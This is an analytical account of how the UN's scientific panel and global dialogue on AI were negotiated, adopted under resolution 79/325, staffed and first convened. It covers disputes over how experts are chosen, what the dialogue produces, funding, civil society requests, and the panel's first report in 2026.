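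Smaller groups also have practical advantages. A few governments with advanced AI industries can settle technical details faster than the UN's 193 members can, and allies may be more willing to share sensitive information about dangerous systems. Smaller groups can also produce binding law, whereas the Compact is not binding. The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, negotiated a convention on AI and human rights that Just Security calls the first legally binding global treaty on AI. But countries outside such a group may have to live with rules and technologies they had no part in shaping. Governments can use both approaches, with a small group working out safety standards while the UN hears from the countries those standards affect.

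Yang's claim is strongest if "inclusive" refers to governments. No body other than the UN gives every state an equal vote on AI, and it may be the only place where many of the 118 countries have any formal say. The claim is more doubtful if the word also covers companies, engineers and campaigners, as Komaitis's criticism of the Compact suggests.

Even governments can take part without having influence. Developing countries took part fully in the talks on the Compact, but the request for a Global Fund for AI was reduced to a request for voluntary financing options. Six months later, some states were proposing a global fund again. A vote in the Assembly cannot make another country pay, and it does not give a government the computing power or specialists it needs to test AI companies' claims.

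Yang came closest to recognizing this in his speech on South-South cooperation, when he said that developing countries must be "meaningfully involved in shaping" the panel and the dialogue. He did not explain what would count as meaningful involvement. States were still negotiating who would sit on the panel and who would choose its members.

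## How the UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI came about

Yang appointed the co-facilitators for the AI panel and dialogue on 8 November 2024, almost seven weeks after member states had asked him to in the Compact. He chose Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, following the usual practice of pairing a developing country with a developed one. In a letter to the other delegations on 2 December, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2024) wrote that Yang had invited them to work closely with member states and ensure "the meaningful engagement of all relevant stakeholders". They mentioned no instructions from him on the design of either body.

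The Compact had settled little of that design. After a first round of general statements on 17 January 2025, the two ambassadors sent delegations a list of questions, including how large the panel should be, who should choose its members and what kind of outcome the dialogue should have (United Nations, 2025). States gave their views on 19 February, a day after a separate session for companies, researchers and civil society groups. According to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, the ambassadors issued an outline on 28 February, a zero draft on 19 March and four revisions between 15 May and 17 July. Delegations went through the zero draft five times.

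### The dispute over who would choose the experts

The zero draft divided the panel into two groups, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), one of a series of updates on the talks for civil society groups. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the panel's work. The Assembly would elect another 40 people to an Advisory Committee, which would contribute to the reports, so governments would have chosen two thirds of the people involved.

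The first revision, of 15 May, merged the two groups into a single panel of 40, and that number did not change again. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a 20-person Independent Appointment Committee that would select the experts. The Secretary-General would appoint half of the committee. A new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the Assembly, would elect the other half from candidates nominated by states. The Plenary would also discuss the panel's work twice a year.

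Both the committee and the plenary were dropped from the draft resolution in less than three weeks. Under the second revision, dated 4 June, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The revision also dropped the three UN offices that the zero draft had named as the secretariat and asked the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources".

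The G77 and China said they could not support this draft, the campaign group Global Partners Digital reported in June. Its *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) says the bloc wanted arrangements that would help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, with governments clearly in charge. Global Partners Digital itself disliked the draft because it thought governments already had too much control over the choice of experts.

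The third revision, of 24 June, gave governments more say. Under the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General would give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by states, and no more than two members could share a nationality. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the panel would now report to the Assembly up to twice a year instead of once, and that UN employees could not serve on it.

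The fourth revision, which the United Nations published on 17 July, removed the reference to state nominations and the limit on nationality. It required only that no more than two members share an affiliation, such as an employer. A country with many universities and companies could therefore have had far more than two people on the panel.

### The dispute over what the dialogue would produce

States also disagreed about whether the yearly dialogue should lead to a negotiated text. Under the first revision, before each dialogue held in New York, the co-chairs would consult on a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt. The third revision called for a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance before the Compact's review in 2027. That proposal was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The fourth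 revision went back to a declaration, which governments would negotiate and other participants could endorse.

In a covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called the fourth revision the "final draft" and placed it under a silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day, 18 July. At least one delegation evidently objected, because a fifth revision followed on 1 August. It is unclear who objected, but the differences between the fourth revision and the text the Assembly adopted suggest what the objections were about.

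The declaration was removed. Instead, the co-chairs of the second dialogue are to hold consultations "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The limit on nationality returned alongside the one on affiliation, as did the "due consideration" for candidates nominated by states. Removing the declaration suited governments that did not want the UN to negotiate rules on AI, above all the United States. The other changes gave the G77 part of what it had asked for. Judging from the wording, this looks like a trade between the two sides.

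### The adoption on 26 August 2025

Yang sent the final draft to member states in a letter dated 18 August (United Nations, *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution*, 2025). The UN library entry for the draft names the President as its submitter (United Nations, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025), but the ambassadors had written the text. No state tried to amend it on the floor.

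The Assembly adopted the draft eight days later without a vote, and Yang appears to have chaired the meeting. The automatic transcript, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), labels the chair as the President, and Costa Rica's delegate thanked "President Yang" for entrusting the talks to her country and Spain. Shortly before, the chair had thanked Kuwait's ambassador at some length for leading the negotiations on Security Council reform. On AI he only read out the title, asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the draft and declared it adopted.

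After the consensus decision, several delegations voiced reservations. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the process had been "tougher than expected" and that the EU was not entirely satisfied. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution, as it had from the Compact. The United States joined the consensus but rejected the references to the Sustainable Development Goals and to gender, and said the dialogue did not need to produce "common understandings". Russia, which had tried to stop the Pact a year earlier, welcomed the new bodies and praised the two ambassadors, but insisted that neither body address military AI.

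The United Kingdom and Iran disagreed about states' role in choosing the experts. The United Kingdom said the limit of two members per nationality "does not create national entitlements or country slots" and gives no delegation a role in designating members. Iran said selection "must remain firmly under the authority of member states". The wording allows both readings, because governments may nominate people and the Assembly appoints the members, but the Secretary-General draws up the list of candidates.

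Iran also listed what the G77 had failed to get: a standing plenary to deal with the panel, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the dialogue every two years, and fellowships for experts from developing countries. But Iraq, speaking for the G77, called the result balanced.

### What resolution 79/325 provides

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel's 40 experts three-year terms. They serve in their personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. The Secretary-General must recommend them for their expertise in AI and related fields while balancing disciplines, regions and gender. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The panel elects up to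 three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, and one co-chair must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one.

The panel's main product is an annual report that draws together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It can also produce shorter briefs on particular subjects, set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means the panel can describe the likely effects of a policy but cannot tell governments to adopt it. Military AI is outside its remit. The panel has no mandate to do its own research, although an earlier outline, summarized in CADE's *Elements Paper for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, would have let it initiate studies of gaps in countries' capacity.

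The dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside a UN meeting that is already on the calendar. It includes a plenary open to governments and others, a segment for senior officials, a presentation of the panel's report and discussions by theme. The resolution lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, including access to high-performance computing;
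- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects;
- compatibility between different approaches to governing AI;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The Assembly's President appoints two co-chairs for each dialogue. They choose its main topics and write a summary, the only document the meeting itself has to produce.

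The resolution provides almost no money. Before the Assembly adopted it, a UN official told members that the costs he could estimate came to $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year after that. These figures left out travel, which the UN expects donors to pay for, and many of the meetings, because nobody had decided where or how to hold them. He added that the UN's ability to do the work would depend on having enough cash.

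Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, were impressed by how specific the resolution was for a UN text but worried about the funding. Manger works on AI governance at Germany's foreign ministry but wrote in a personal capacity. They noted that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which is central to supporting both bodies, had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary contributions. They wanted clear rules for vetting donors so that technology companies could not buy political influence. The resolution requires contributions to be public but does not specify which donors the UN should refuse.

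### What civil society groups asked for

Yang had asked the two ambassadors to meaningfully involve people outside government. Rahimi-Midani (2025) reports in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* that civil society, academia and industry were invited only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The UN's timetable supports this. Apart from a consultation with stakeholders on 18 February and an "information session" on 2 April, every session it lists was for governments. It also lists three weeks in February for written submissions.

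Two days after the April session, seven organizations, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19, and three individuals sent the ambassadors their objections to the zero draft. One of the individuals, Konstantinos Komaitis, had criticized the Compact for moving debates deeper into the UN. Their letter, Derechos Digitales' *Written Follow-up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), called the draft too vague and too centred on governments. The table compares the adopted resolution with the letter's main requests and one that Global Partners Digital added in June.

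| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| A panel free from political influence, with no unclear role for an elected Advisory Committee | The committee is gone, but states can nominate experts and the Assembly appoints them |
| Continuing disclosure of members' interests | Included |
| A say for outside groups in selecting the panel (June) | Not included |
| A structured and funded role for civil society | "All relevant stakeholders" can join the dialogue; travel support depends on donors |
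| No outcomes negotiated by governments alone | No declaration, but governments will hold consultations on "common understandings" |
| Human rights as the foundation of both bodies, with a defined role for the UN human rights office | Human rights are one of the dialogue's seven subjects; the resolution does not mention the office |
| A safer and more accessible venue than New York, such as Geneva | Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 |

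The groups did best where some governments wanted the same thing. The EU also cared about the panel's independence, and the United States also opposed a negotiated text. The groups had less success with requests that would have cost money or given outsiders a formal place in the process. Global Partners Digital also complained about the exclusion of military AI, which it feared would keep out systems with both civilian and military uses. The Compact had already excluded military AI, so there was little chance of changing this.

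Rahimi-Midani, an environmental scientist who founded the company Poseidon-AI, also criticized the limits on nationality and affiliation. He thought they could keep out some of the best experts while still letting powerful states quietly influence appointments. He is probably right about the experts, since much of the leading AI research comes from a few countries and companies. But without a limit on nationality, those countries could have filled much of the panel, and the reports would have been harder to present as the work of the whole UN.

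### The launch and the vote on the panel's members

Yang's last recorded step on the dialogue was a letter of 29 August 2025 about its launch meeting (United Nations, *Letter from the President of the General Assembly*, 2025). He left office eleven days later. His successor, the former German foreign minister Annalena Baerbock, presided over the launch in New York on 25 September.

In her speech, Baerbock was more specific about AI than Yang had been in his year as President. She spoke of biased systems that deprive people of jobs, and of deepfake pornography, which she said targets women in 99 percent of cases. She named three larger problems: a few companies and countries hold most of the technology, rules are not keeping up with it, and it uses enormous amounts of energy. She also quoted the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, who soon took part in the process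 herself, on the danger to truth.

Secretary-General Guterres then opened the call for candidates, and more than 2,600 people applied. The UN's ITU, UNESCO and Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. Guterres sent the Assembly his list of 40, which it approved on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Around 70 of the 193 member states did not vote at all.

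Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the panel "a significant overreach" by the UN and complained that the choice of members had not been transparent. Six months earlier, her government had let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote. The complaint about transparency has some merit, since the Secretary-General made the final selection and the states voted on the list as a whole. Ukraine abstained because of one candidate, the Russian AI regulation expert Andrei Neznamov. But the G77 welcomed the list, and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for it.

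The panel has two American members, the most that the resolution allows from one country: Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota, who works on data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. Their government's opposing vote does not remove them because members serve in their personal capacity. China also has two members, Song Haitao and Wang Jian. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the members' terms run until February 2029. The co-chairs are Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his research on neural networks and his warnings about the risks of advanced AI.

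### The first Global Dialogue, July 2026

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first dialogue. They began consulting governments about it on 13 January 2026, a month before the panel had any members. The panel's co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June. The dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit.

The panel finished its first report in time for the meeting, less than five months after the Assembly appointed it. According to ITU, Guterres drew three main points from the report: the speed of AI development, the concentration of power over AI, and how persuasive AI-generated falsehoods can be. He said that companies were deploying the technology faster than anyone, including its developers, could keep up with. Mishra and Manger had criticized the UN's own process as slow, calling the wait until 2026 "an eternity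 in AI timelines". An annual report that relies on already published research will also always lag somewhat behind the newest systems.

Participants discussed the findings in four groups of themes. The resolution provides only for a summary by the co-chairs, so the meeting committed no government to anything. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) at the meeting, Uruguay thanked a joint secretariat led by UNESCO and the ITU and supported by the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The zero draft had named these three bodies and the second revision had removed them, but all three ended up with a role in the secretariat.

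Others besides the UN hosted international meetings on AI that summer. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and told the Assembly about it on the day the panel's resolution passed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed the summer's meetings and described the two leading AI powers as moving further apart. The next dialogue is due in New York in 2027, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation. Its co-chairs will have to seek "common understandings", which the United States has already said are unnecessary.
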